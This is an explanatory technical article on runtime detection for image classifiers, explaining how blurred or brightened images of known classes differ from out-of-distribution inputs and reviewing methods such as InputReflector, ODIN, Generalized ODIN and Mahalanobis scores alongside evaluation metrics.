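# Telling blurred, brightened or zoomed images apart from out-of-distribution inputs at runtime

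## Three kinds of image a deployed classifier meets

An image classifier assigns each image one class from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9. Its developers train it on labelled examples and test it on other images from the same collection. Images in deployment vary more than the collection did. The camera may lose focus, the light may change, or someone may submit a picture of something that is not on the list. Out-of-distribution detection is the field of machine learning that looks for such unfamiliar inputs, and most of its methods only sort images into familiar and unfamiliar. This is often too coarse, because a blurred image of a known class and an image of something outside the list need different responses. A runtime check has to tell them apart without access to the correct label.

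A classifier for handwritten digits might receive three images: a clean "7" from the same source as its training images, a "7" that has been brightened but that a person can still read, and a small grey photograph of a shirt. The classifier outputs a digit for all three. Its answer for the clean "7" is almost certainly right, its answer for the brightened "7" may be right or wrong, and any digit is wrong for the shirt. *Generalizing Neural Networks by Reflecting Deviating Data in Production* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool for this problem called InputReflector. The paper's opening examples are a brightened "7" that a digit classifier labels "1" and a blurry dress that a clothing classifier labels "pullover".

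### From pixels to a class

A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels enters the network as 784 numbers between 0 and 255. The network's feature layers turn these into another list of numbers, the embedding. Training adjusts the layers until the embeddings of different classes are easy to separate, so the embeddings of two clean sevens are usually closer together than those of a seven and a three. Many detectors of unfamiliar images measure these distances.

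The classification layers then compute one number per class from the embedding, called a logit. With logits $z_1, \dots, z_{10}$, a function called softmax gives the probability of class $i$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_{10}}}$$

The ten probabilities are positive and add up to 1, and the classifier outputs the class with the largest. Suppose the shirt gets a logit of 5 for "1" and 0 for each of the other nine digits. The probability of "1" is then $e^5/(e^5+9)$, about 94%. If all ten logits were 4 lower, at 1 and −4, the support for every digit would drop, but the probability of "1" would still be 94%, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

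This calculation has no option for "none of these". The design makes sense under the closed-world assumption, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes as the assumption that the data in use come from the same distribution as the training and test data. When the assumption fails, the network's output often doesn't show it. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) calls deep networks notorious for overconfident predictions on images from outside their classes.

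One obvious fix is to show the network some non-digits during training. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) tested one such method, Outlier Exposure, which trains the network to spread its probabilities evenly over the classes when the image is an outlier. It was close to perfect on some small benchmarks but performed poorly on large ones. They attribute much of the small-scale success to overlap between the training and test outliers. This is a serious limitation in deployment, because developers cannot list in advance everything that is not a digit.

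### Normal, transformed and out-of-distribution images

The clean "7" is an in-distribution (ID) image, meaning one like those in the training set. In experiments, researchers use the dataset's own test images as ID images. The brightened "7" is a transformed image, meaning one that shows a known class and that a person can still recognise after a change such as blur, brightness, contrast or zoom. Researchers also call such images "deviating" or "covariate-shifted". The shirt is an out-of-distribution (OOD) image because it shows none of the classifier's classes.

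Whether an image is OOD depends on the classifier's list of classes. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for OOD detectors, gives the example of a classifier whose list runs from "airplane" and "bird" to "truck". Apples and mountains are OOD for it, but a blurry dog is ID because "dog" is on the list. The same picture can therefore belong to different groups for different classifiers. A photograph of a house number is OOD for a classifier of animals and vehicles, but Yang and colleagues count it as a covariate-shifted ID image for a classifier of handwritten digits, since it shows a digit in an unfamiliar style.

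A blurred shirt is still OOD for a digit classifier, since blur does not make it a digit. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026), a study of image streams in which a change of weather or light affects every image at once, puts such images in a separate category, covariate-shifted OOD. A "7" too blurred for anyone to read is harder to place. Xiao and colleagues group these unreadable images with images from foreign datasets as OOD, so their OOD figures cover a mixture and are not directly comparable with figures from papers that test on foreign datasets alone.

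The terms covariate shift and semantic shift describe the same difference for whole collections of images. In covariate shift, the distribution of images, $P(X)$, changes between training and use, while $P(C \mid X)$, the probability of each class $C$ given an image $X$, stays the same. Hodge and colleagues list causes such as using a model at night that was trained on daytime images, a faulty camera that produces blurred images, and more rain or fog than the designers anticipated. Semantic shift is a change in what the images show. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines it as the appearance of classes absent from training.

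Wang and colleagues formally define semantic shift as the reverse of covariate shift, with $P(C \mid X)$ changing and $P(X)$ fixed. Taken literally, this does not fit the shirt example, because a stream of digits that starts to include shirts also has a new $P(X)$. The formula describes a pure case that real test data rarely match. Wang and colleagues note that both shifts occur together when a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of object photographs, receives scene photographs. Strictly, only a collection of images can shift, so calling a single image "covariate-shifted" loosely means that it looks like a draw from a shifted collection.

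The term "distribution-preserving", which some descriptions use for blur, brightening and zoom, is also imprecise. Adding 100 to every pixel of a white "7" on a black background raises the background from 0 to 100, a value it never has in clean training images, so the distribution of pixels changes. Blur also changes it, by replacing sharp edges with greys. The label stays the same, so "semantic-preserving", the term Xiao and colleagues mostly use, is more accurate, though it holds only up to some strength of blur. They set that strength separately for each image, at the crash degree, the point where the classifier first gets the image wrong.

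### Four datasets and how they serve as each other's outsiders

The InputReflector experiments draw on four public datasets, which also appear in much of the other work on this problem.

| Dataset | Content (10 classes each) | Format | Training / test images | OOD set for it in InputReflector's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 28×28, greyscale | 60,000 / 10,000 | Fashion-MNIST |
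| Fashion-MNIST | Clothing, shoes, bags | 28×28, greyscale | 60,000 / 10,000 | MNIST |
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles | 32×32, colour | 50,000 / 10,000 | SVHN |
| SVHN | Digits from house numbers | 32×32, colour | 73,257 / 26,032 | none (serves only as an OOD set) |

MNIST is old and easy, and *Fashion-MNIST* (Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf, 2017) cites accuracies above 99.7% on it. Xiao and colleagues built the Fashion-MNIST dataset from the online shop Zalando's product photographs as a harder replacement with the same format and split. In their comparison of classical methods, a support vector classifier that reached 97.3% on MNIST reached 89.7% on Fashion-MNIST. The CIFAR-10 figures come from *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, a page by Krizhevsky, one of the dataset's creators. The digits in SVHN (Street View House Numbers) come from Google Street View, according to JuliaHub's *The Street View House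 Numbers (SVHN) Dataset*, and TensorFlow's catalogue lists 531,131 images beyond the two main sets.

An OOD dataset must contain only classes the classifier wasn't trained on, and it helps if the images already fit the network's input. Clothing images meet both conditions for a digit classifier, and vice versa. SVHN images fit a CIFAR-10 network's input because the two datasets have the same image size and colour channels.

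The dataset pairs differ in difficulty. Yang and colleagues class Fashion-MNIST as "near-OOD" for MNIST because the two share a similar background style. Zhang and colleagues class MNIST and SVHN as "far-OOD" for CIFAR-10 because digits differ from animals and vehicles in both meaning and low-level statistics, which makes them easier to detect. They use CIFAR-100, a related dataset of other everyday objects, as a near-OOD set. A high score on CIFAR-10 against SVHN is therefore fairly weak evidence that a detector works well, because one that reacts only to an image's appearance could do well on that pair and still flag blurred CIFAR-10 images as out-of-distribution.

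The foreign classes also need checking for overlap. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from another of their OOD sets, Tiny ImageNet, because they overlapped with CIFAR's. Transformations can also make images from different datasets look alike. Xiao and colleagues report that trousers from Fashion-MNIST look like the digit "1" after a change of contrast, and they give this as the main reason their tool had trouble telling transformed clothing from MNIST digits.

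### What a runtime monitor does

A runtime monitor checks each input, or a stream of inputs, while the classifier is in use and can raise an alarm. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) defines it more narrowly, as a binary classifier that filters out the main classifier's unsafe predictions. A monitor usually assigns each image a score and compares it with a threshold. In Zhang and colleagues' version, an image counts as out-of-distribution (OOD) if its score reaches the threshold and as in-distribution otherwise. One threshold on one score can separate images into only two groups, so a monitor needs something more to tell normal, transformed and OOD images apart. InputReflector uses two thresholds on a distance between embeddings.

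Monitors also differ in what they examine. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built three monitors for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The operational design domain monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the system's design range. The OOD monitor measures the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and flags any value that is extreme relative to the training images. The third monitor, for what they call out-of-model-scope inputs, looks inside the network for signs that the prediction is wrong. For one of their two tests, they altered 2,212 images using brightness changes, two kinds of blur, fog and noise, at three strengths each. The position data did not change, so the operational design domain monitor could not detect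 the alterations. An image-property check can miss semantic shift because it can flag a very bright "7" but not a shirt whose measured properties fall in the normal range.

Dario and colleagues keep the last two monitors separate because a network can correctly classify an image unlike its training data and misclassify an ordinary one. Researchers disagree about whether a monitor should detect unfamiliar images or misclassified ones, and so about whether a blurred image that the classifier gets right should raise an alarm.

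### AUROC and TNR at 95% TPR

Papers mostly compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which doesn't require fixing a threshold. The curve plots the share of positives (the images the detector is looking for) that the detector catches against the share of negatives it wrongly flags, as the threshold moves. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative.

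Suppose two normal images score 0.1 and 0.4, and two OOD images score 0.3 and 0.8. That makes four pairs of one OOD and one normal image. The OOD image with 0.8 scores higher than both normal images, and the one with 0.3 scores higher than only the normal image with 0.1. The OOD image therefore scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 75%, compared with 50% for guessing.

A system in use needs a threshold. The true negative rate (TNR) at 95% true positive rate (TPR) is the share of negatives that pass when the threshold is set so that the detector catches 95% of the positives. In the small example, catching 95% of two OOD images means catching both, so the threshold must be 0.3 or lower. The normal image at 0.4 then raises a false alarm and the one at 0.1 passes, so the TNR is 50%. Some papers instead report the false positive rate at 95% TPR, which is 100% minus the TNR.

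Two detectors with the same AUROC can have very different TNRs. For example, suppose two detectors each score 20 OOD and 20 normal images. Detector A scores 18 of the OOD images above every normal image and the other two below every normal image. Detector B scores two of the normal images above every OOD image and the other 18 below every OOD image. Both put 360 of the 400 pairs in the right order, for an AUROC of 90%. But to catch 19 of the 20 OOD images, detector A must also flag every normal image, for a TNR of 0%, while detector B flags only two, for a TNR of 90%.

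The choice of which group counts as positive also affects how the detectors rank, though not their AUROC. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD images as the positives. Yang and colleagues treat ID images as the positives and measure the share of OOD images a detector accepts when it accepts 95% of the ID images. By that measure, detector A accepts 10% of the OOD images and detector B accepts all of them, which reverses the ranking.

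The choice of negative images matters just as much. *A Shared Encoder Is Not a Shared Task* (2026) reports a test on CIFAR-10 that treated five of the ten classes as known. Standard OOD scores separated new classes from clean images of known classes with an AUROC between 0.94 and 1.00. When the known images were randomly altered in photometric properties such as brightness and colour, the AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.57, which is close to guessing. The drop is very large, but it comes from one experiment on one split of one dataset.

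### What a wrong decision costs

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) notes that missed detections reduce safety and needless alarms reduce availability. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) points out that a monitor that lets nothing pass makes the network safe but its performance bad. Suppose a camera with a dirty lens sends 100 images to a digit classifier. Ninety are blurred digits, of which the classifier gets 80 right, and ten show no digit at all. A monitor that rejects every odd-looking image rejects all 100, which stops 20 errors but discards 80 correct answers. Until someone cleans the lens, the system is useless or a person has to read every image. A monitor that accepts every image keeps the correct answers but lets the 20 errors through, which could be unsafe if a machine acts on them.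 A monitor that can tell blurred digits from foreign objects rejects only the ten images without a digit and keeps the 80 correct answers. It still lets through ten misclassified digits, but those have a right answer, so rejecting them is only one of the system's options.

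## How transformed test images are made and when they stop being recognisable

To test whether a monitor can tell a blurred "7" from an out-of-distribution input such as a shirt, researchers need many transformed images with known labels. They make these by applying a formula of adjustable strength to clean, labelled images. A light blur leaves a "7" readable, but a heavy one turns it into a grey smudge that it makes little sense to label "7". Researchers set the limit between the two in different ways, and where they set it determines which images a detector should accept.

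### The six operations in InputReflector's tests

*Repairing Failure-inducing Inputs with Input Reflection* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2022), the InputReflector paper, transforms images with six operations, each with a strength set by a number $d$, the degree. The paper describes them mostly in words, and the formulas below are the usual way to write them. In these formulas, $x(u,v)$ is the value of the pixel at horizontal position $u$ and vertical position $v$, measured from the centre of the image.

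| Operation | New value at $(u,v)$ | Range of $d$ | Degree that changes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | average of the pixels around $(u,v)$, with Gaussian weights | 0 to 5 | 0 |
| Brightness | $\min(255,\ x(u,v)+d)$ | 0 to 255 | 0 |
| Contrast | $d \cdot x(u,v)$ | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Zoom | $x(u/d,\ v/d)$ | 1 to 5 | 1 |
| Rotation | $x(u\cos d + v\sin d,\ -u\sin d + v\cos d)$ | 0° to 360° | 0° |
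| Horizontal shear | $x(u + d\,v,\ v)$ | 0 to 1 | 0 |

For contrast, a smaller degree means a stronger change. For the other operations, apart from rotation, a larger degree does.

Gaussian blur gives a pixel $k$ steps away the weight

$$G_\sigma(k) = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-k^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

and averages first along the rows and then along the columns. With $\sigma = 1$, the weights are about 0.40 for the pixel itself, 0.24 for each direct neighbour and 0.05 at two steps. A white vertical line one pixel wide on a black background (255 against 0) becomes a soft band with the values 14, 62, 102, 62, 14. With $\sigma = 5$, the peak is only about 20, and the band is about 12 pixels wide at half its height, in an image 28 pixels wide. Xiao and colleagues don't define their degree of blur any further. If it is $\sigma$, the top of their range would leave little of a handwritten digit.

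Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2021) present *TSS*, a method for proving that a classifier's answer won't change under a given range of transformations. They show that two Gaussian blurs in a row equal one stronger blur. The values of $\sigma^2$ add, so blurs with $\sigma = 3$ and $\sigma = 4$ combine into one with $\sigma = 5$.

The other three operations move pixels. The classifier's input has a fixed size, so zooming in means cropping. A zoom of 2 shows a quarter of the picture, and a zoom of 5 shows a patch less than 6 pixels wide from a 28-pixel-wide image. A shear of 0.5 shifts a row 10 pixels above the centre sideways by 5 pixels, so the image leans.

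Rotated pixels land between grid positions, so the software averages neighbouring values (interpolation), which slightly softens the image. Li and colleagues point out that, because of interpolation, rotating an image by 15° twice doesn't give quite the same image as rotating it by 30° once. Rotation also leaves empty corners for the software to fill. Black corners are invisible on a digit with a black background but obvious on a CIFAR-10 photograph, and a detector could learn to react to them instead of to the rotation.

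### Brightness, contrast and clipping

Pixel values can't exceed 255, so after adding a constant the software sets everything above 255 to 255. This is clipping. Four pixels show what it does:

| Operation | Pixel A | Pixel B | Pixel C | Pixel D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 60 | 150 | 240 |
| Brightness, $d = 100$ | 100 | 160 | 250 | 255 |
| Brightness, $d = 200$ | 200 | 255 | 255 | 255 |
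| Contrast, $d = 0.5$ | 0 | 30 | 75 | 120 |
| Contrast, $d = 0.01$, rounded | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Pixels C and D differ by 90 before brightening, by 5 after adding 100, and by 0 after adding 200. Subtracting the 200 again gives 0, 55, 55, 55, so nobody can recover the original from the brightened image. The lightest areas lose detail first. The folds of a pale shirt, with values from 180 upwards, disappear once the degree reaches 75. A person can still read a white "7" on black at a degree of 200, because its strokes are at 255 and the background is at 200.

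Changing the contrast multiplies every pixel value by a degree between 0 and 1, so no value goes above 255 and nothing is clipped. The image gets darker, but doubling every value in the fourth row restores the original exactly. Information is lost only if the software stores whole numbers and the degree is tiny, as in the last row, where C and D have the same value.

Li and colleagues write brightness and contrast changes as $e^k(x+b)$, where $b$ is the added constant and $e^k$ the contrast factor. Their formula has no clipping, so it is always reversible. For pixel D, whose value is 240, adding 100 and then halving gives 170 by the formula, but 127.5 if the software clips the sum to 255 before halving. A guarantee based on the formula is exact only for images whose pixels stay within range.

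### The crash degree

For each image and each operation, Xiao and colleagues search for the crash degree, which is the strength at which the classifier first gives a wrong answer, and they use the image transformed at that strength. Suppose a tester blurs a "7" in steps of 0.5, and the classifier answers "7" at 0.5 and 1.0 but "1" at 1.5. The crash degree is then 1.5. With steps of 0.1, the search might have stopped at 1.2. Xiao and colleagues don't report their step size.

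The crash degree depends on both the image and the classifier. A larger network might classify the same "7" correctly up to a blur of 2.5, so the image at a blur of 1.5 would be a test image for one network but not the other. Xiao and colleagues tested three networks, and each needs its own set of transformed images.

Some images have no useful crash degree. ConvNet, the smallest of the three networks, classified 80.17% of the clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly and got about a fifth wrong. By definition, the crash degree of a misclassified clean image is the one that changes nothing, so the "transformed" image would be identical to the normal one. Xiao and colleagues don't say whether they dropped these images. A classifier may also classify an image correctly again after its first failure. One that misreads an "8" turned by 90° may well get it right at 180°, where it looks like an "8"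 again.

This way of choosing images makes them harder for the classifier than a random sample. If a tester takes 100 sevens whose crash degrees for blur lie between 1 and 3 and blurs each by a random amount between 0 and 3, the classifier will still read many of them correctly. The crash search instead yields 100 sevens that the classifier gets wrong. Its accuracy on them is zero by construction, which exaggerates the benefit of any method that gets even some of them right. But each selected image is altered only to the lowest strength in the search that causes a failure, so the random sample will contain many blurrier sevens.

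A search can find transformations that most people would call mild but that make a classifier fail. Li and colleagues report that an attacker who randomly changes brightness within ±40% can cut a state-of-the-art ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 21.8%.

The search itself does not ensure that an image stays recognisable. Xiao and colleagues write that they manually confirmed that each transformed image is recognisable. With three datasets of 10,000 test images each, six operations and three networks, there could be up to 540,000 images, which would take up to 150 hours to check at one second each. They don't report how many people checked, whether the checkers knew the original label, or how many images failed.

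In a study on Fashion-MNIST, Merlo, Marhaba and colleagues (2021, *Models of Computational Profiles*) fixed a range of transformation strengths that preserved the images' meaning before looking for failures. They started with a wide range, altered a few images with random strengths from it, looked at the results, and narrowed the range until the altered images kept their meaning. For their experiments, they rotated each of the 60,000 training images until the classifier's answer went from correct to incorrect, and kept only the misclassified images.

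They then compared the network's internal activity for these rotated images with its activity for normal images and for images of random pixels. For seven of the ten classes, the activity for rotated images spread widely and overlapped with that for normal images, while the activity for random-pixel images mostly stayed apart. Statistical tests still found clear differences between the training images and the rotated images as groups. But a single image at its crash degree can produce activity much like that of a normal image, so the crash degree doesn't mark the point where an image becomes unfamiliar to the network.

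### "Extremely transformed" images

Xiao and colleagues also want altered images that belong on the out-of-distribution side. They make them by adding two degrees:

$$d_{\text{extreme}} = d_{\max} + d_{\text{crash}}$$

Here $d_{\text{crash}}$ is the image's own crash degree and $d_{\max}$ is the largest crash degree for that operation. If the most robust image fails at a blur of 4.5 and a "7" fails at 1.5, the "7" gets a blur of 6. Every extreme image is then more blurred than every transformed image in the test. Xiao and colleagues count these extreme images as OOD and write that neither networks nor people can recognise them. They also use extreme versions of the training images to train their detector.

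The recipe makes sense for blur and zoom. A zoom of 6 leaves a patch less than 5 pixels across, which could come from almost any image. It also works for shear when the sum is close to 2, because a row 10 pixels from the centre then moves almost 20 pixels sideways and its contents leave the frame.

Brightening adds a constant to every pixel value and caps the result at 255. Adding 255 or more turns every image into the same white rectangle. Adding 210 raises a black background to 210 and every pixel that started at 45 or higher to 255, so a digit would still be faintly visible.

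Taken literally, the recipe fails for contrast and rotation. A smaller contrast degree changes the image more, so adding degrees weakens the change. For example, 0.9 plus 0.3 is 1.2, which makes the image brighter than the original. Xiao and colleagues presumably measured the strength of contrast some other way for this step, but they don't explain how. Rotation wraps around, so 300° plus 90° is the same as 30°, a milder change than the 90° that caused the failure. People can also recognise a shirt at any angle, so it is hard to accept the claim that nobody can recognise the extreme images for rotation. No measurement supports that claim for any of the six operations.

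Even where the recipe works, it doesn't locate the boundary between transformed and OOD images. In the example, the "7" counts as transformed at a blur of 1.5 and as OOD at a blur of 6, and the test contains no version in between. A lens that slowly goes out of focus produces every blur in that range. A detector could score well on both groups and still switch from "transformed" to "OOD" at a blur of 2, when the digit is still readable, or at 5, long after it has become unreadable.

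### Fixed severity levels

Other researchers choose the transformation strengths in advance and apply them to every image, whether or not the classifier fails. The best-known set of this kind for small images is CIFAR-10-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019 and which is still used. *TASTE* (Kozyra and Reinert, 2026) describes it as applying 19 kinds of corruption to CIFAR-10 images, including noise, blur, fog, snow, contrast changes and compression artefacts, each at five severity levels, which gives 95 altered versions of every image.

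Because the images don't depend on the classifier, researchers can compare different networks on the same set, which isn't possible with crash degrees. The set also includes many altered images that a classifier gets right, so it is closer to what a camera in poor conditions might produce. But the same severity level can affect images differently. A blur that hardly affects a truck filling the frame might erase a distant bird, and both images keep their original labels.

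Levels aren't comparable between operations either. In a separate test on MNIST, Kozyra and Reinert shifted digits horizontally and vertically by increasing distances, and rotated others by angles from −90° to 72° in steps of 18°. They first added a black border, enlarging the images from 28 by 28 to 64 by 64 pixels, so that no part of a shifted digit would leave the picture. The classifier's accuracy stayed the same at every shift distance but fell as the rotation angle grew.

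CIFAR-10-C has no severity level at which an image becomes OOD, so researchers have to label the whole set as either in-distribution or OOD. Kozyra and Reinert describe the corruptions as largely preserving what the images show, yet in their benchmark a detector should flag the corrupted images. The ten detectors they compared reached AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.63 on these images, compared with 0.71 to 0.85 on other datasets such as SVHN. That is weak for their purpose, but in full-spectrum detection, where a detector should accept corrupted images of known classes, a detection score that barely reacts to corruption would be a good sign.

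### Grading images by degree of shift

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that the search for a boundary is a mistake. They compare it to the Sorites paradox, the puzzle of how many grains of sand one can take from a heap before it stops being a heap. Class labels don't settle where the boundary lies. "African bush elephant" counts as a new class for a classifier trained with only the broader label "African elephant", and a photograph of an athlete counts as new even if the athlete wears a T-shirt and "T-shirt" is a known class. They propose measuring how far each image has shifted from the training data instead of deciding whether it is OOD.

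Their known images come from ImageNet-1K, a collection with 1,000 classes, and their test images from the much larger ImageNet-21K. They measure distances with CLIP, a network trained to give matching images and captions similar embeddings. The method has four steps:

1. They write captions that differ either in content ("a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a gasket") or in style ("a photo of a dog" and "a sketch of a dog").
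2. With these captions they train a matrix that rearranges CLIP's embedding, so that the first half changes with content and the second half with style.
3. They apply the same matrix to images, and measure how far each test image is from nearby ImageNet-1K images, separately for each half. The distance in the first half is the degree of semantic shift, and the distance in the second half is the degree of covariate shift.
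4. They cut each scale into eight levels, which gives 64 groups.

The matrix separates content from style imperfectly. Long and colleagues classified ImageNet-1K images with 67.49% accuracy using only the content half of the embedding, close to the 70.11% from the full embedding. The style half gave only 7.31% by itself, but guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%, so the style half still holds some content.

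The grid has very few images with almost no semantic shift and a large covariate shift, which is where blurred and brightened images belong. Of the 11.6 million images that Long and colleagues sorted, about a million fall in the lowest semantic level, and only 63 of those are in the three highest covariate levels. ImageNet-21K contains different photographs, not deliberately altered copies of known images. To fill the gaps, Long and colleagues used an image generator to make 5,000 images for each group, in 51 styles such as stained glass, pixel art and papercut. These are closer to transformed images, but showing a dog as a papercut is still a different kind of change from blurring a photo of it.

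Long and colleagues tested eight existing detectors on both collections, always treating the graded images as the ones to detect. On ImageNet-21K, the AUROC of most detectors rose by nearly 40 points from the lowest to the highest semantic level, and changes in style had much less effect. On the generated images, many detectors flagged images more easily as the style became more extreme. Long and colleagues conclude that beyond some point detectors treat the style itself as out-of-distribution.

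The grid can show how a detector's behaviour changes along each scale, which a single AUROC can't. But because it uses CLIP to judge the images, it has CLIP's limits instead of the classifier's. It would be less reliable for heavily blurred images, which CLIP handles poorly. On ImageNet-C, which applies corruptions to ImageNet-1K images, the accuracy of the full CLIP embedding fell from 70.11% to 44.39%. If CLIP fails to recognise a blurred dog, the measured semantic shift may be large even though a person would recognise the dog at once.

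### Recognition by people

Human recognition is the most natural limit because it is part of the definition of a transformed image and, unlike the crash degree, doesn't depend on the classifier under test. Xiao and colleagues and Merlo and colleagues both rely on it, but they judged the images themselves and published no recognition rates. A smudge is also easier to accept as a "7" just after seeing the original than to identify without help.

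Measuring when altered images stop being recognisable would require people who haven't seen the originals. A tester could show them images altered at various strengths, offer the ten classes plus "can't tell", and record how many answers are right. If 98 out of 100 people recognise a "7" at a blur of 1.5, 70 at a blur of 3 and 15 at a blur of 5, the image at 1.5 is clearly a transformed image and the one at 5 is close to out-of-distribution.

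Long and colleagues object to a related task, manually removing known objects from OOD test sets, because it is labour-intensive and introduces individual bias. Asking many people reduces the bias but adds labour. It also doesn't settle where to set the limit, since the recognition rate probably falls gradually as the blur increases. One tester could reasonably set the limit for a "7" at 90% recognition and another at 50%, and the blur of 3 in the example would be OOD for the first and transformed for the second.

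Rotation can also leave an image recognisable but with the wrong label. Nearly everyone would immediately read a "6" turned by 180° as a "9". The image is sharp and clearly shows a digit, so it isn't OOD for a digit classifier, but the answer "9" would be scored as an error if the test set kept the label "6".

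## Why one score with one threshold confuses transformed and out-of-distribution images

Most detectors give each image a single score, computed from the classifier's output, its embedding or the activity of its inner layers. The score measures how far the image is from the training images, but not whether it differs in appearance or in what it shows. A brightened "7" and a photograph of a shirt both differ from a training set of clean digits, so both can fall on the same side of the threshold.

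### Maximum class probability and ODIN

The simplest score is the largest softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline in 2016. A low value suggests an unfamiliar image. The score needs no extra training, but it inherits softmax's overconfidence. *Generalized ODIN*, by Hsu, Shen and colleagues, cites an earlier finding that a classifier trained on MNIST digits gave random noise a class probability of 91%.

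An older method called ODIN tries to improve the score in two ways. It first divides every logit by a large number $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax:

$$S_{\text{ODIN}}(x) = \max_i \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Hsu and colleagues set $T$ to 1000. At that temperature all ten probabilities are close to 10%, and the score is approximately $\frac{1}{10} + \frac{z_{\max} - \bar z}{10\,T}$, where $\bar z$ is the average logit. It therefore ranks images by how far the largest logit lies above the average. Three invented images show the effect:

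| Image | Logits | Maximum class probability | ODIN score, $T = 1000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly blurred "7" | 10 for "7", 8 for "1", 0 for the rest | 88% | 10.08% |
| Shirt | 5 for "1", 0 for the rest | 94% | 10.05% |
| Strongly blurred "7" | 1.5 for "7", 1.2 for "1", 0 for the rest | 28% | 10.01% |

The shirt gets a higher maximum class probability than the slightly blurred "7", because the "7" also resembles a "1". ODIN ranks these two correctly, but both scores rank the strongly blurred "7" below the shirt. Heavy blur removes the edges that the network's feature layers respond to, so the support for every digit weakens. The shirt still has sharp edges and large bright areas, some of which match features of a "1". Any threshold low enough to accept the strongly blurred "7" therefore also accepts the shirt.

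ODIN's second step changes every pixel by a tiny amount in the direction that raises the score, then recomputes the score. The score tends to rise more for ID images than for OOD images. The original method chooses the size of the change separately for each OOD dataset, using OOD examples. Hsu and colleagues instead try six sizes and keep the one that gives the highest total score on held-out ID images, so they need no OOD data.

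### Generalized ODIN

Hsu and colleagues explain overconfidence by a condition that the classifier leaves unstated. Its probabilities hold only if the image comes from the training distribution, an event they write as $d_{\text{in}}$. By the rule of conditional probability,

$$p(y \mid d_{\text{in}}, x) = \frac{p(y, d_{\text{in}} \mid x)}{p(d_{\text{in}} \mid x)}$$

The numerator is the probability that image $x$ is in-distribution and shows class $y$, and the denominator is the probability that it is in-distribution. For an OOD image both should be small, but their quotient can still be large. In Hsu and colleagues' example, 0.09 divided by 0.1 gives a class probability of 0.9 for an image that has only a 10% chance of being in-distribution.

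They build this fraction into the classifier by computing each logit as

$$f_i(x) = \frac{h_i(x)}{g(x)}$$

Here $h_i$ measures how well the embedding matches class $i$, and $g$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the network also computes from the embedding. Training uses only the class labels, and it can increase the correct class's logit, $h_i/g$, by raising $h_i$ or lowering $g$. For typical images $h_i$ rises easily, while for unusual ones more of the increase comes from lowering $g$. Suppose a clean "7" has $h = 6$ for "7", $h = 0$ for the other digits and $g = 0.9$, while an odd-looking image has $h = 2$ for "7", $h = 0$ for the other digits and $g = 0.3$. Both have a top logit of 6.7 and a class probability of about 99%, but $h$ for "7" is three times as large for the clean image.

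The detector uses the largest $h_i$, or $g$ itself, as its score. Hsu and colleagues say that the structure encourages $h_i$ to behave like the numerator of the probability formula and $g$ like the denominator, but does not guarantee it.

Even if it worked perfectly, the score would not separate transformed from OOD images. Hsu and colleagues distinguish semantic shift from non-semantic shift, in which known classes appear in a different form, such as sketches. They observe that a model generally can't tell the two apart, and they use the single variable $d$ for both. A readable "7" that is much brighter than any training image does not come from the training distribution, so the ideal value of $p(d_{\text{in}} \mid x)$ for it is low, as it is for a shirt. The method is meant to reject both, which suits an application where the classifier is trusted only on familiar-looking images, but not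 one that should recover the "7". Xiao and colleagues use Generalized ODIN as a baseline for InputReflector.

### Distance to class means

The Mahalanobis score works with the embedding $f(x)$ instead of the output. The detector first computes the average embedding $\mu_c$ of each class's training images and a matrix $\Sigma$, the covariance, which records how much embeddings spread in each direction. The score is

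$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \max_c \; -(f(x)-\mu_c)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)$$

The Mahalanobis score is the negative squared distance to the nearest class mean, with each direction measured relative to its usual spread. Suppose embeddings have two dimensions, the mean for "7" is (10, 0), and the standard deviations are 3 in the first dimension and 1 in the second, with no correlation. An image at (16, 0) has a squared Mahalanobis distance of $(6/3)^2 = 4$. An image at (10, 4) is closer in Euclidean distance, but its squared Mahalanobis distance is $(4/1)^2 = 16$, because sevens vary less in the second dimension. The full method computes this score at several layers and adds the scores.

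The distance ignores direction once it has adjusted for spread. An image at (10, −4) also has a squared distance of 16. If brightening moved sevens upwards in this space and shirts lay below them, the two groups would be easy to separate in the embedding but would have the same Mahalanobis score. The confusion in this example comes from reducing the embedding to one number, so changing the threshold would not help.

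### SelfChecker's comparison of layers

SelfChecker, an earlier tool by several of the InputReflector researchers, checks whether a network's inner layers indicate the same class as its final prediction. It uses the training images to estimate how each class's activations are distributed in each layer. For a new image, it finds the class whose training activations are densest around the image's own in each selected layer. SelfChecker raises an alarm when most of these classes differ from the final prediction, and it can suggest an alternative class.

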